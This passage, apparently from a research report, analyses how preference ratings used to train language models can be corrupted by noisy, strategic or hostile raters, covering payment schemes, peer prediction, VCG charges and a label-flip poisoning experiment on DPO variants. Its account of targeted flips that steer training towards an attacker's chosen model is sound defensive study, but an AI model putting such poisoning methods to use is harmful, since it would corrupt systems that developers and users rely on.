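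Aiyer and colleagues wanted to build services such as a shared backup system for 500 students in a dormitory, who would store copies of each other's files. Some computers might fail or fall under an attacker's control, and many students might try to store their own files without giving up any disk space. The paper therefore divides participants into three groups, whose initials give BAR its name:

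- **Byzantine** participants may do anything for any reason, including malfunction, malice or a goal that the designer doesn't know.
- **Altruistic** participants follow the rules even when breaking them would pay.
- **Rational** participants break the rules exactly when doing so increases their own benefit, which the designer knows how to calculate.

Among raters, the Byzantine group would include attackers and noisy raters, and the rational group would be the strategic raters. Under the stricter of the paper's two standards, the system's guarantees must hold despite the Byzantine participants, and following the rules exactly must be in every rational participant's interest. The other standard allows rational participants to deviate from the rules as long as the guarantees still hold.

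Aiyer and colleagues built a working backup system on this model, but they needed strong assumptions. At most (n − 2)/3 of n participants may be Byzantine, or 166 of 500 students. Rational participants who collude count as Byzantine. A trusted authority must control who joins, so the model doesn't suit thumbs-up votes from accounts that anyone can create.

The system also relies on catching cheats. If a computer signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data in a signed message, the two messages prove that it broke the promise. A rating can't prove that a rater lied, because she may really prefer the answer she chose.

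Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, gave the combined requirement a precise form. They start from a plan that tells each participant what to do, and define three properties:

- The plan is **k-resilient** if no group of up to k people can depart from it in a way that benefits any of its members.
- The plan is **t-immune** if nobody else ends up worse off, whatever up to t people do.
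- The plan is **(k,t)-robust** if it combines the two, so that no group of up to k people can gain by departing from it even while up to t others behave arbitrarily.

The first property is strict enough to rule out departures that help one member of the group at another's expense. Honest reporting fails this test when the system uses the median rating. If the rater at 8 bribes the rater at 5 to report 10, the median rises to 6. The rater at 5 gets a worse assistant, but the bribe may make up for it. Abraham and colleagues chose the strict version because one person may threaten, pay or control the others.

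The median also fails the second test, even for t = 1. If the rater at 8 reports 0 by mistake, the median falls to 4, and everyone who wanted 5 or more is worse off. Almost any useful rule would fail when raters disagree, since moving the result towards some of them moves it away from others. Immunity requires that attackers do no damage, which a breakdown point does not guarantee because it only limits the damage.

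Abraham and colleagues could meet this standard because they studied tasks in which people want the same thing. In their main example, each person holds a share of a secret, and combining a certain number of shares reveals it. With enough spare shares, the others can recover the secret even if some people withhold or falsify theirs. The version with the weakest assumptions about what people want requires 3(k + t) < n, so with 100 people, k and t can add up to at most 33. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a set of talk slides, states that with fewer people, no protocol can do this without knowing what the participants want. With cryptography and more knowledge of people's preferences, 2t + k < n is enough.

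Even a shared goal may not be enough if taking part requires effort. Wong, Levy and colleagues (2011) proved in *Regret Freedom Isn't Free* that when sending a message reduces the sender's utility, the only (k,t)-robust plan is one in which nobody sends any. The computer receiving the first message may have crashed, in which case the sender would have done better not to send it, and a plan that can leave her with that regret isn't robust. The theorem is about communication, but careful rating also takes effort, and a rater may similarly wish she hadn't bothered if an attacker cancels out her work.

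Wong and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, under which participants could choose what is best given their expectations about faults, or what gives the best result in the worst case, and accept that they may regret it later. Having many participants can also help, since *Fault tolerance in large games* shows that some kinds of large game are naturally resilient to irrational players and to coalitions.

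In Eliaz's model, a planner wants to achieve a particular outcome and knows that up to k of n people may be faulty, but not who they are or what they will do. Following the plan must be best for everyone else, whoever the faulty people are and whatever they do. If k is zero, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by deviating alone. If k is n − 1, it is close to strategyproofness, because following the plan must be best for each person whatever the others do.

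Eliaz also requires the outcome to remain acceptable when up to k people depart from the plan. The second-price auction meets the first requirement but not this one.

His solution asks all participants to announce everybody's preferences and propose an outcome. If all but k of them agree, their proposal wins. If k + 1 disagree, they can overturn it by uniting behind an alternative that, according to the majority's announcement, none of them should prefer. They would have little reason to do this if the announcement were true, and at least one of them can't be faulty.

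This works when k is below n/2 − 1, so a group of nine can include up to three faulty people. But the participants must know each other's preferences, and raters who never meet don't. The planner's goal must also meet some technical conditions, such as treating an outcome as acceptable if all but one person likes it best. The method may also leave some bad equilibria, but Eliaz argues that people are unlikely to settle on them, because each person would have to guess what the others expect the faulty ones to do.

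A developer who can accept a range of results may get much of this protection from the median. With one faulty rater among the nine, the median stays between 4 and 6, and with three it stays between 3 and 7. The remaining raters still do best by being honest, and they don't need to know what anyone else wants.

Barak and colleagues get the two properties from separate data. The developer has the raters' own reports and a prediction of what each rater wants, and a share δ of the predictions may be completely wrong. If δ is small, the developer takes the geometric median of the predictions, which limits the damage from bad ones, and ignores the reports, so nobody can gain by lying in them. If δ is large, the developer ignores the predictions and applies a strategyproof rule to the reports.

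With two qualities, the predictions give the better guarantee if fewer than about 8.6% of them are wrong. But if the developer gets them from raters' earlier ratings, a strategic rater has a reason to lie in those ratings.

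## What payment can and cannot change

None of the rules described so far involves payment. Most professional raters work for money, so a developer can also influence their ratings through their pay. Whether this works depends on what a rater wants.

### Effort and outcomes

Economists use the word "strategic" for two kinds of rater. One wants to earn a fee with as little work as possible and doesn't care how the model turns out. In this report, that person is a noisy rater, though one who would read more closely if it paid more. The other cares about the trained model and chooses ratings to change it. In this report, "strategic" refers only to this second kind.

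Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *How Humans Help LLMs* and model the effort motive. Their rater judges some share of the comparisons carefully and picks at random for the rest. A random pick matches the honest mark half the time, so a rater who is careful on 80% of comparisons reverses 10% of her marks. This is the uniform-flip model with a flip rate of 10%, except that the rate depends on her pay. She won't change how she marks in response to a new aggregation rule, but a developer who cuts her bonus should measure the flip rate again.

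Some noise has nothing to do with motivation, so paying raters more won't reduce it. A rater who can't follow a proof won't judge it any better if the pay is higher.

### Check questions

Developers usually reward careful rating by hiding a few questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Suppose a batch contains one such question, and a rater gets a $2 bonus for answering it correctly. If she is right 95% of the time when she reads carefully and 50% when she guesses, care raises her expected bonus from $1.00 to $1.90. If she values the extra time and effort at $0.60, she comes out $0.30 ahead by reading carefully. If she values them at $1.20, she would rather guess unless the developer raises the bonus above $2.67.

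More check questions make luck matter less. If the batch contains ten and the bonus requires eight correct answers, a careful rater earns the bonus 98.8% of the time and a guesser 5.5%. The same $2 bonus now pays a careful rater $1.87 more than a guesser on average.

But raters can respond by working just hard enough to pass. When there are enough check questions that luck hardly matters, a rater can reach the pass mark of about 80% by reading two-thirds of the items and guessing the rest. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if raters' effort were fixed, the randomness in who gets the bonus would fall exponentially as the developer added check questions. Because raters adjust their effort to just reach the pass mark, it falls only slightly faster than one over the square root of the number of check questions.

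A developer could instead pay raters a small amount for each check question they pass. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares this scheme with an all-or-nothing bonus by how much worse off the developer is under each than if it could observe effort directly. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts this shortfall to about a quarter under pay per check and to a little under half under the bonus. According to the paper on golden questions, however, pay per check gives the developer less control over how much effort raters choose.

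That paper also tested check questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person judged which answer was safer in nine pairs, two of which were checks, and could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both checks right. Half of the people saw checks that looked like the other questions, while the other half saw checks that contained an instruction to select a particular answer.

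| Type of check | Accuracy on other questions, passed | Accuracy on other questions, failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Ordinary-looking checks apparently separated careful raters from careless ones better, though the difference is modest for groups of this size. Liu and colleagues suggest that such checks may also encourage care, but their experiment can't show this because every rater could earn the bonus, so there was no comparison group.

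*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), which gives advice on paying participants in studies of how people make decisions with AI, warns that large bonuses may not bring better work and suggests trying a scheme on a small scale first. Check questions can also become less effective over time. In *Deep Bayesian Trust*, Goel and Faltings (2018) point out that raters can learn to recognise these questions when a developer gives everybody the same ones.

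### Lies that checks don't catch

A check question needs an answer that almost everyone accepts, and a strategic rater has little reason to lie on such questions. Suppose he wants the model to give fewer warnings and receives 100 comparisons. Careful raters agree on 70 of them, including all ten checks, and are split on the other 30. He marks the 70 honestly and picks the less cautious answer in each of the 30. His chance of the bonus is still 98.8%, the same as an honest rater's. The bonus may even make him more effective, because it encourages careful reading, which shows him which answers would lead the model to give fewer warnings.

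The developer could add contested questions to the checks, but she would then be paying raters to agree with her, and raters who sincerely disagreed would lose their bonus.

Having an expert re-rate a sample has the same problem. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculated how many comparisons an expert would need to inspect to tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one. Even if the expert knew how the whole population would split on every pair, three of the four datasets required between 100 and 500 comparisons per rater, because people disagreed about so many pairs.

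One proposal is to show each rater some comparisons twice and check whether her marks match. A rater who tosses a coin repeats her mark half the time. If a rater repeats 95% of her marks when she reads carefully, one who reads carefully on 80% of comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest repeats 86%. This test doesn't require knowing the right answers and doesn't penalize unusual opinions. But it would also pass a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either one, and a strategic rater who tells the same lie twice.

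### Paying for informative agreement

When there is no answer key, a developer can check raters against one another, but paying them simply to agree would be a mistake. Suppose dangerous answers are rare and easy to miss. A rater who spots a danger thinks there is a 40% chance that another rater will call the answer dangerous too. If she spots nothing, she puts that chance at 10%. If she is paid for matching the other rater, she can expect to earn more by calling a dangerous answer fine even when she has spotted the danger, because she expects "fine" to match 60% of the time and "dangerous" only 40%.

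Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a solution called peer prediction. The system turns each report into a forecast of what another rater will report, and pays for the accuracy of the forecast. In the example, "dangerous" becomes a forecast of 40% and "fine" a forecast of 10%. If the system scores forecasts by squared error, a rater who has spotted the danger can expect these errors:

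reporting "dangerous": 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24

reporting "fine": 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.33

The rater does better by being honest. This is also true if she has spotted nothing, since her error is then 0.09 if she is honest and 0.18 if she is not. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which means each rater does best by being honest if the others are. The developer can also scale up the payments until they cover the effort of reading.

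There are also other equilibria. If all raters call every answer fine without reading it, they earn more than honest raters would, because their forecasts of 10% have an error of only 0.01, compared with an average of about 0.11 for honest raters.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows how to choose the scoring rule and adjust the method so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. But the original form of peer prediction requires the developer to know the 40% and the 10% in advance. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, in a large class of methods that don't need this knowledge, honesty can never pay more than certain agreements to swap labels, such as calling every dangerous answer fine and every fine answer dangerous.

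Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, consider raters who need a reason to make an effort as well as to report honestly. Their method gives each rater several items, rewards two raters for agreeing on the same item, and subtracts the agreement expected between their reports on different items.

Suppose half of all answers are dangerous, and two raters each judge 90% of them correctly, with independent errors. Their reports match on 82% of shared items and 50% of the time on different items. They are paid the difference, which averages 0.32 units per item. If one of them guesses, or both always say "fine", the difference is zero. If both swap the labels, they still earn 0.32, but this takes as much work as honesty and requires everyone to coordinate.

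Most ratings of language models are comparisons. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts peer prediction to comparisons, under assumptions that include the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. Its tests used data on people's tastes in sushi and music, not on AI outputs.

Goel and Faltings's method, Deep Bayesian Trust, combines agreement with check questions. It uses check questions to estimate the accuracy of a few raters, then assesses more raters by comparing their answers to other questions with those of the first few. The newly assessed raters can then be used to assess others in the same way. If a rater who is 90% accurate agrees with a new rater on 74% of shared items, the new rater must be right 80% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

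The payment depends on a rater's accuracy on dangerous answers plus their accuracy on fine ones, minus 1. A rater who is 80% accurate on both gets 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Guessing or always saying "fine" gets zero. If the 80% accurate rater swaps the labels, they get −0.6, so honesty pays more. This holds even if other raters are dishonest, because the calculation allows for their estimated error rates. In Goel and Faltings's simulation, giving 30 check questions to five people was enough to start a chain that assessed 780 people. In a small preliminary study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers paid this way spent more time on hard language questions and answered more accurately.

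### When raters want something else

These guarantees assume that raters care only about their pay and effort. A strategic rater also cares about the model, so he compares what a lie costs him with what it might achieve.

Suppose the developer pays 10 cents for agreeing with another rater on a comparison, minus the usual allowance for chance agreement. If a rater expects 95% of others to share his honest mark, reversing it costs him 9 cents on average. If he expects 55% to share it, reversing it costs him 1 cent. Lying therefore costs least on contested comparisons, where a strategic rater most wants to lie. One cent may be enough to keep a lone rater honest if his marks barely move the model, but it won't stop an organised group or someone paid by a competitor. A sincere dissenter who expects only 30% of others to agree with her would earn 4 cents more on average by reversing her mark.

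Deep Bayesian Trust has a similar gap. Its proof assumes that a rater follows the same strategy on every item in a batch, which is reasonable for someone who is merely lazy. A rater who is honest on easy items but lies on contested ones breaks that assumption. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the calculation also assumes that raters' errors are independent and that each item has a single right answer, which a contested comparison may not have.

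Methods that rely on agreement alone are also vulnerable to collusion. A group of raters could decide to mark whichever answer comes first alphabetically. Without judging the answers, they would agree on every shared comparison and on half of the others, and earn 0.5 units per item, more than the honest pair's 0.32.

A developer can make this riskier by checking some items herself. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016), an unknown share of raters is reliable, and the others may do anything, including attack. The paper proves that a manager can pick out most of the good items, with few bad ones among them, by judging a small number of items herself, and that this number doesn't grow with the size of the crowd. If the share of reliable raters halves, each rater has to do roughly eight times as much work. The method works whatever the raters' motives,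 but it relies on the manager's own judgment of quality, so it can't settle a dispute about how cautious an assistant should be.

### Raters who ask a language model

Raters who all ask the same language model can give matching answers without a secret agreement. Asking a model is also the easiest way to pass a check question. If the model passes as often as a careful reader and using it takes effort worth $0.05 to the rater, she keeps $1.85 of the expected bonus in the original example, compared with $1.30 if she reads carefully and $1.00 if she guesses.

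A language model is likely to pass the checks because of how developers may choose them. The paper on golden questions recommends using a reward model to find comparisons with clear answers. On most of the paper's six datasets, the reward model matched the recorded preference in over 90% of the comparisons it was most certain about. Another AI model will probably answer those correctly too.

The other safeguards have the same weakness. A language model that answers consistently passes the repeated-comparison test. If raters copy the same model, peer prediction even pays them for sharing its errors, and the developer unknowingly counts that model's answers many times.

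The best-known figure on crowd workers' use of language models comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts and estimated, from keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text, that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The result is now old, and it concerns writing, where such help is especially convenient, so it isn't an estimate of how many raters hand over their comparisons. Comparisons are also harder to police, because a click contains no text to analyse.

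*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses the problem of raters copying language models when the data has no answer key. A developer could run the popular models on the same comparisons and pay only for agreement between raters that the models' answers don't explain. Two raters who had copied a model would earn nothing for agreeing, but they would be paid if they had both noticed an error that the models missed. Honest raters often agree with the models too, and would earn less when they did.

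### Charging raters for their influence

A different kind of payment, called a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, addresses the outcome motive directly by charging each participant for the effect of their report on everyone else. The charge is what the others would have got without this participant, minus what they get when she takes part.

In the earlier example, answer A was worth 0.5 points to both the detail rater and the clarity rater. The detail rater lied to get answer B, which was worth 0.75 points to her and nothing to the clarity rater. Suppose each point is worth a dollar and the developer charges VCG payments. If the detail rater is honest, A wins and she pays nothing, because A would have won without her. If she lies, B wins and she pays the $0.50 that the clarity rater loses. This leaves her with $0.25 instead of $0.50, so she does better by being honest.

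*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies payments to training. Several groups, such as the departments of a company, share one language model, and each reports its size and a reward model. Training maximises the groups' total reward, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating, but the paper proves that a version of the VCG payment makes the method strategyproof, meaning that no group can gain by lying. If the reported rewards contain small errors, the possible gain from lying stays correspondingly small.

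Computing the exact charge takes a lot of processing, because the developer needs one extra training run per group to find out how the model would have turned out without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest shorter runs, or reusing versions saved during the main run, though each shortcut weakens some of the guarantees. In their simulation, which used Llama 2 models and no human participants, one group wanted harmlessness and the other wanted humour. Groups gained by overstating their size or playing down the other group's wishes when there were no charges, but did best by being honest when charges applied.

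Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, charge advertisers for influencing a chatbot's replies as it generates them, with no training required. Standard VCG requires finding the best possible reply, which is infeasible, and honesty may no longer be the advertisers' best strategy if the system uses a worse one. Their method generates a set of candidate replies and picks one at random, giving better odds to those that advertisers prefer and the original model is more likely to produce. It uses a different payment formula that keeps honesty the best strategy for any number of candidates. In their tests, 20 candidates came close to the ideal.

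Both proposals suit customers who expect to pay. They are less suited to hired raters, who expect to be paid, or to ordinary users, who are unlikely to pay to click thumbs-down.

These payments also offer little protection from an attacker with money. Suppose the other raters together value avalanche warnings at $600, and an attacker reports that removing the warnings is worth $1,000 to her. The rule removes them and charges her $600. If the damage really is worth $1,000 to her, she pays. By the rule's measure this is a good result, because it maximises the total reported value. The $600 charge also leaves out any harm to hikers who aren't raters.

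With two accounts, she might not have to pay at all. If each reports a value of $1,000, either report alone would be enough to remove the warnings, so neither account changes the result on its own and the charge for both is zero. Sun and colleagues limit how much a single group can report, but this gives an attacker another reason to open more accounts. VCG guarantees that honesty is best for each participant acting alone, which doesn't cover one person controlling two accounts.

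## What happens when a defence meets the wrong kind of rater

A developer choosing a defence has to guess what kind of bad rater they face, and may guess wrong. The table lists the main mismatches and the evidence on each.

| Defence built for | Raters it meets | What happens | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Attackers | The correction can amplify the false marks | Experiment |
| Noise | Honest raters | The correction exaggerates majorities | Arithmetic, with indirect support from an experiment |
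| Noise | Strategic raters | Lies in a shared direction survive, however much data arrives | Proofs and arithmetic |
| One kind of attack | Another kind | Trimming removes honest marks and misses most false ones | Experiment |
| Attack | Noisy raters | Trimming changes little | Experiment |
| Attack | Honest or strategic raters | The developer loses good data, and a filter can reward lying | Experiment and a worked example |
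| Strategic raters | Noisy raters | The developer needs more ratings | Proof and arithmetic |
| Strategic raters | Attackers | The rule counts attackers like anyone else | Worked example |

### A noise correction under attack

The most direct test comes from *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, an October 2026 preprint by Yang, Xu and Lai. They took 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset based on Reddit posts, reversed 48,000 of them (30%) and used several methods to train models on the altered data. They describe 30% as a severe stress test and don't claim that real attacks are this large.

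Each model's score is its distance from the clean model, the model that ordinary DPO produces from the unaltered data. For each of 5,000 test prompts, both models divide their probability among the same 100 candidate answers. The distance is the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the clean model's probability for an answer to the other model's. Each answer is weighted in the average by its probability under the clean model. A score of 0 means that the two models give each answer the same probability.

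The researchers chose which comparisons to reverse in three ways:

- **Random flips** hit every comparison with the same probability.
- **Highest-impact flips** hit the comparisons whose two answers differ most in the features that the model uses, because reversing these changes training most.
- **Targeted flips** steer training towards a model that the attacker has chosen. In this test, the target differed from the starting model as much as the clean model did, but in the opposite direction. The attacker picks comparisons one at a time, looking for the reversal that best matches the change she still needs.

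| Training method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO, told that 30% of marks are flipped | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with an extra penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with the same penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO, the noise-corrected version of DPO, ended up a quarter as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did when the flips were random, but almost four times as far when they were targeted. Its distance under targeted flips was 1.079, which means that it typically gives the clean model's answers about a third of the probability that the clean model gives them (e to the power of 1.079 is 2.9). Ordinary DPO under the same attack gives them about three quarters of that probability.

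The developer had the flip rate exactly right in both cases. Only the pattern of the flips was different.

Suppose a developer knows that 30% of the marks are false but doesn't know whether they are random or targeted. Switching from ordinary DPO to rDPO reduces the distance by 0.031 if the false marks are random and increases it by 0.790 if they are targeted. The switch therefore lowers the expected distance only if the chance of a targeted attack is below about 4%.

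Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to marks that differ from what the model predicts, did almost as badly as rDPO under the targeted attack. Once a model starts to learn from an attacker's marks, its predictions move away from the honest marks that contradict them, so the method may give less weight to the honest marks.

### Why the correction backfires

Under ordinary DPO, reversing a mark always changes the total push on the model by 1. The honest mark has a weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it, and the reversed mark has a weight of p in the opposite direction.

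The rDPO correction adds η/(1 − 2η) to every weight, where η is the assumed flip rate. At η = 0.3 this is 0.75, so an honest mark now has a weight of 1.75 − p and a flipped mark has a weight of 0.75 + p in the wrong direction. A flip changes the total push by

(1.75 − p) + (0.75 + p) = 2.5 = 1 / (1 − 2 × 0.3)

The correction has made each flip two and a half times as powerful. It still works for random flips because it also strengthens the honest marks. Compared with the push of 1 − p that clean data would give, each honest mark pushes 0.75 too far in the right direction, and each flipped mark falls short by 1.75. With 70% honest marks and 30% flipped ones, the average error is

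0.7 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 1.75 = 0

When flips are random, this cancellation works in every part of the data, because about 30% of the marks on any subject are flipped. An attacker can keep the overall rate at 30% and still prevent the cancellation.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 comparisons are about safety, and she reverses all 300. Under ordinary DPO, the total push on safety is wrong by 300 units, and the push on everything else is right. Under rDPO, the error on safety grows to 300 × 1.75 = 525 units, and the correction pushes the 700 honest comparisons 700 × 0.75 = 525 units too far. The two errors cancel across the dataset as a whole, but the model is still trained wrongly on safety questions.

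More generally, if a share f of the marks on a subject is flipped, the average error per mark on that subject is −f under ordinary DPO and 2.5 × (0.3 − f) under rDPO. The correction reduces the size of the error when f is between about 21% and 50%, and increases it otherwise. This calculation treats subjects as separate, but training a real model on one subject also affects what it does on others.

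The proof by Chowdhury and colleagues covers only random flips, so the experiment doesn't contradict it. The weights of the rDPO and Dr. DPO models ended up 54 to 58 units from those of the clean model. The attacker's target was only about 40 units away, and ordinary DPO moved about 31.

### Good results on real ratings

The correction can look good on ordinary data. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on about 27,000 safety comparisons without adding any flips. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, rDPO's win rate was 2 to 13 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's for all four models. On the three newer models, rDPO also cut the share of answers that a safety classifier labelled unsafe from 11–27% to 4–7%. That share barely changed on the oldest and smallest model.

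Assuming too high a flip rate exaggerates the majority's preference, which could explain this result even if random noise describes these raters poorly. If no marks are flipped but the assumed rate is 30%, a 65% preference becomes (0.65 − 0.3)/0.4 = 87.5%. This may raise the score when both the majority and the judge prefer safe answers. Label smoothing, which weakens preferences, had a lower win rate than ordinary DPO on three of the four models, as expected if exaggeration raises the score.

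Dr. DPO did even better than rDPO in these tests, although they were the two worst methods under the targeted attack. So we can't tell much from a method's results on ordinary ratings about how it will behave when somebody chooses the errors.

A developer may also fail to notice that the data is corrupted. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted increasing shares of the labels used to train models of 86 million to 2 billion parameters. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels was enough to halve the reward signal, but it hardly changed the models' accuracy on pairs of answers, a standard test. Similarly, uniform flips at a rate of 25% halve the more popular answer's lead but don't change which answer is ahead.

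Asking raters to confirm their marks may not reveal the problem either. In Wu's experiment, human raters failed to notice 91% of the secretly swapped preferences.

### Trimming for the wrong attack

Yang, Xu and Lai propose a defence against attackers. It measures how much the two answers in each comparison differ, which determines how far flipping the mark could move training. If the developer thinks an attacker has flipped at most K marks, the method removes the K comparisons with the largest differences and trains on the rest. Mandal and colleagues' trimming instead removes comparisons that fit badly with the others. Yang, Xu and Lai's newer method doesn't use the marks to choose what to remove, so an attacker can't keep a comparison in the training data by changing its mark.

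The method worked almost perfectly against highest-impact flips. The attacker had flipped the 48,000 comparisons with the largest differences, and the method removed exactly those, reducing the distance from 0.155 to 0.018.

Against targeted flips, this defence did worse than no defence, with a distance of 0.335 instead of 0.289. The attacker chose comparisons for the direction in which they pushed, and many of them had only moderate differences. Of the 48,000 comparisons the developer removed, 20,232 were flipped and 27,768 were honest. This left 27,768 flipped comparisons among the remaining 112,000, so the flip rate fell only from 30% to about 25%. The developer also lost many of the honest comparisons that pushed hardest against the attack.

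For both attacks, the method has a proven limit on how far any set of at most K flips can move the final model from the clean one. The paper states that this worst-case limit doesn't guarantee an improvement in every case.

The problem wasn't a bad guess about the attacker's budget either. In a smaller experiment, the researchers flipped 20% of the marks in three datasets and tried assumed budgets from 0% to 32%. They picked the best budget by comparing each result with the clean model, which a real developer couldn't do. Plain trimming did best with an assumed budget of zero in eight of nine runs.

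Trimming made little difference when the flips were random. The distance was 0.039 with trimming and 0.041 without it, a difference smaller than the variation of about 0.003 between runs. This makes sense, because about 30% of the removed marks were flipped, the same share as in the rest of the data.

### Paying for protection that nobody needed

If a developer trims 30% of the data and there is no attack, the distance is 0.018. The distance is the same against highest-impact flips, because the method removes the same comparisons in both cases and only honest marks remain. The whole distance therefore comes from the lost data. A softer version of the method, which reduces the weight of high-impact comparisons instead of removing them, gives a distance of only 0.007 on clean data but 0.064 against highest-impact flips.

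The extra penalty in the table protects more broadly because it discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, whoever is pushing it. Under the targeted attack, it reduced ordinary DPO's distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it further to 0.118. But the penalty also limits what the model learns from honest raters. It added 0.069 to the distance on clean data and roughly doubled the distance with random flips, from 0.041 to 0.087.

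The penalty reduces the distance by 0.159 if the targeted attack happens and increases it by 0.069 if the data is clean. If these are the only two possibilities, the penalty lowers the expected distance only when the attack is more than about 30% likely. Few developers would consider such a large attack that likely, but one who cares most about avoiding disasters might still want the penalty.

When the researchers' attack flipped only 5% of the marks, every method with the penalty ended up further from the clean model than ordinary DPO did, in all three datasets. At 20% and 30%, the penalty helped in all three.

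These numbers come from a simple model that scores answers by a weighted sum of 384 features, and the result for rDPO under targeted flips comes from one attack on one dataset. In a preliminary test with a small neural network, trimming again did worse than no defence unless the researchers added the penalty, but the test didn't include rDPO. The scores measure distance from the clean model. A distant model isn't necessarily worse, though one pulled towards the opposite of what raters wanted probably is. The attacker also knew every comparison in the dataset, which few real attackers would.

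### A filter that makes lying pay

None of the simulated raters in that experiment changed their behaviour in response to the defence. Strategic raters would, and a small change to the nine-rater example shows how. Suppose the most cautious rater honestly wants 9 instead of 8, so the honest reports are

2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9

The developer worries about attackers, so she drops every report more than 3 points from the median and averages the rest. The median is 5, so she keeps reports from 2 to 8. If the top rater honestly reports 9, the filter removes her report and the result is 37/8 = 4.625. If she reports 8, the filter keeps her report and the result is 45/9 = 5. The rater wants a cautious assistant, so she does better by understating how much caution she wants.

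A plain mean also rewards lying, but less. If she honestly reported 9, the mean would be 5.11, and exaggerating to 10 would raise it to 5.22, a gain of 0.11. With the filter, she gains 0.375 by lying, more than three times as much, so the filter the developer added to keep out bad reports gives an honest rater more reason to exaggerate.

The filter also does little against an attacker who knows how it works. Suppose such an attacker replaces the top rater and wants no warnings at all. If she reports 0, the median falls to 4, and the filter keeps only reports from 1 to 7 and removes hers. The result is 4.625, the same as when the filter removed the honest rater who wanted 9. If she reports 1 instead, the filter keeps her report and the result is 4.22. Without a filter, her report of 0 would have brought the mean to 4.11, so the filter limits her influence by only 0.11.

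The developer could move extreme reports to the edge of the accepted range instead of dropping them. An honest 9 would then count as 8 and the result would be 5, so the top rater would gain nothing by reporting 8 herself. Liu and colleagues' method, CompassDPO, does something similar in training. It pulls the largest losses in each batch towards a threshold and keeps the comparisons, because some may be hard but honest.

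Moving extreme reports doesn't make the rule strategyproof. The rater who wants 7 could still report 8 and raise the result from 5 to 5.11. The plain median would give neither rater a reason to lie.

### Noise methods and strategic raters

Methods for noisy raters rely on errors pointing in different directions. Strategic raters who want the same outcome lie in the same direction, so their lies act like shared errors, and collecting more ratings doesn't help.

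The raters don't need to coordinate for this to happen. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this point with a mixture model, in which raters are sometimes in a state that shifts their preferences. The paper is about psychological strain, but the same arithmetic applies to lying. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of reporting 2 points too high, the errors don't cancel out, and the average is 0.4 points too high for any number of raters.

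Noise correction can make such lies more effective. Suppose 100 raters are evenly split between two answers, and ten of them, five on each side, want to push the model towards answer A. If all ten mark A, its share rises from 50% to 55%. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 30% then corrects 55% to (0.55 − 0.3)/0.4 = 62.5%. The liars moved the recorded share by 5 points and the developer's estimate by 12.5, the same factor of 2.5 that helped the attacker. The higher the flip rate a developer assumes, the more a strategic rater can gain from each false mark.

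Filters meant to remove careless raters can also help strategic ones, because a strategic rater who tells the same lie every time is perfectly consistent. If two of ten raters are strategic and the developer removes three careless ones, the strategic share rises from 20% to 29%. Such filters can have a large effect on results. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, dropping inconsistent raters changed many majority verdicts.

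The earlier example about humour and bullet points, from Kleine Buening and colleagues, shows how bad this mismatch can get. The training method in their proof allows for random error in the marks by using cautious estimates of each rater's preferences, but it assumes raters are honest. More data only narrows those estimates around the preferences the strategic rater is pretending to have.

Hao and Duan proved that methods in the style of Dawid and Skene can fail to identify the most accurate rater when raters misreport to gain influence, so the developer's average regret may not fall no matter how long training lasts. In their experiments, their own rule did better than standard methods at fine-tuning language models, but they assumed that raters want influence rather than a different assistant.

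No published experiment seems to test rDPO, or a similar correction, on strategic raters. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by giving simulated raters different preferences, letting each choose the marks that bring the trained model closest to what they want, and comparing ordinary DPO with rDPO. So far, the evidence for this mismatch consists of worst-case proofs and small calculations, which show that the harm is possible but not how large it would usually be.

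### Rules for strategic raters in other company

A developer can make the opposite mistake and guard against strategic raters when the problem is attackers or noise. A strategyproof rule doesn't stop attackers from reporting what they want, as the earlier example with four attackers showed.

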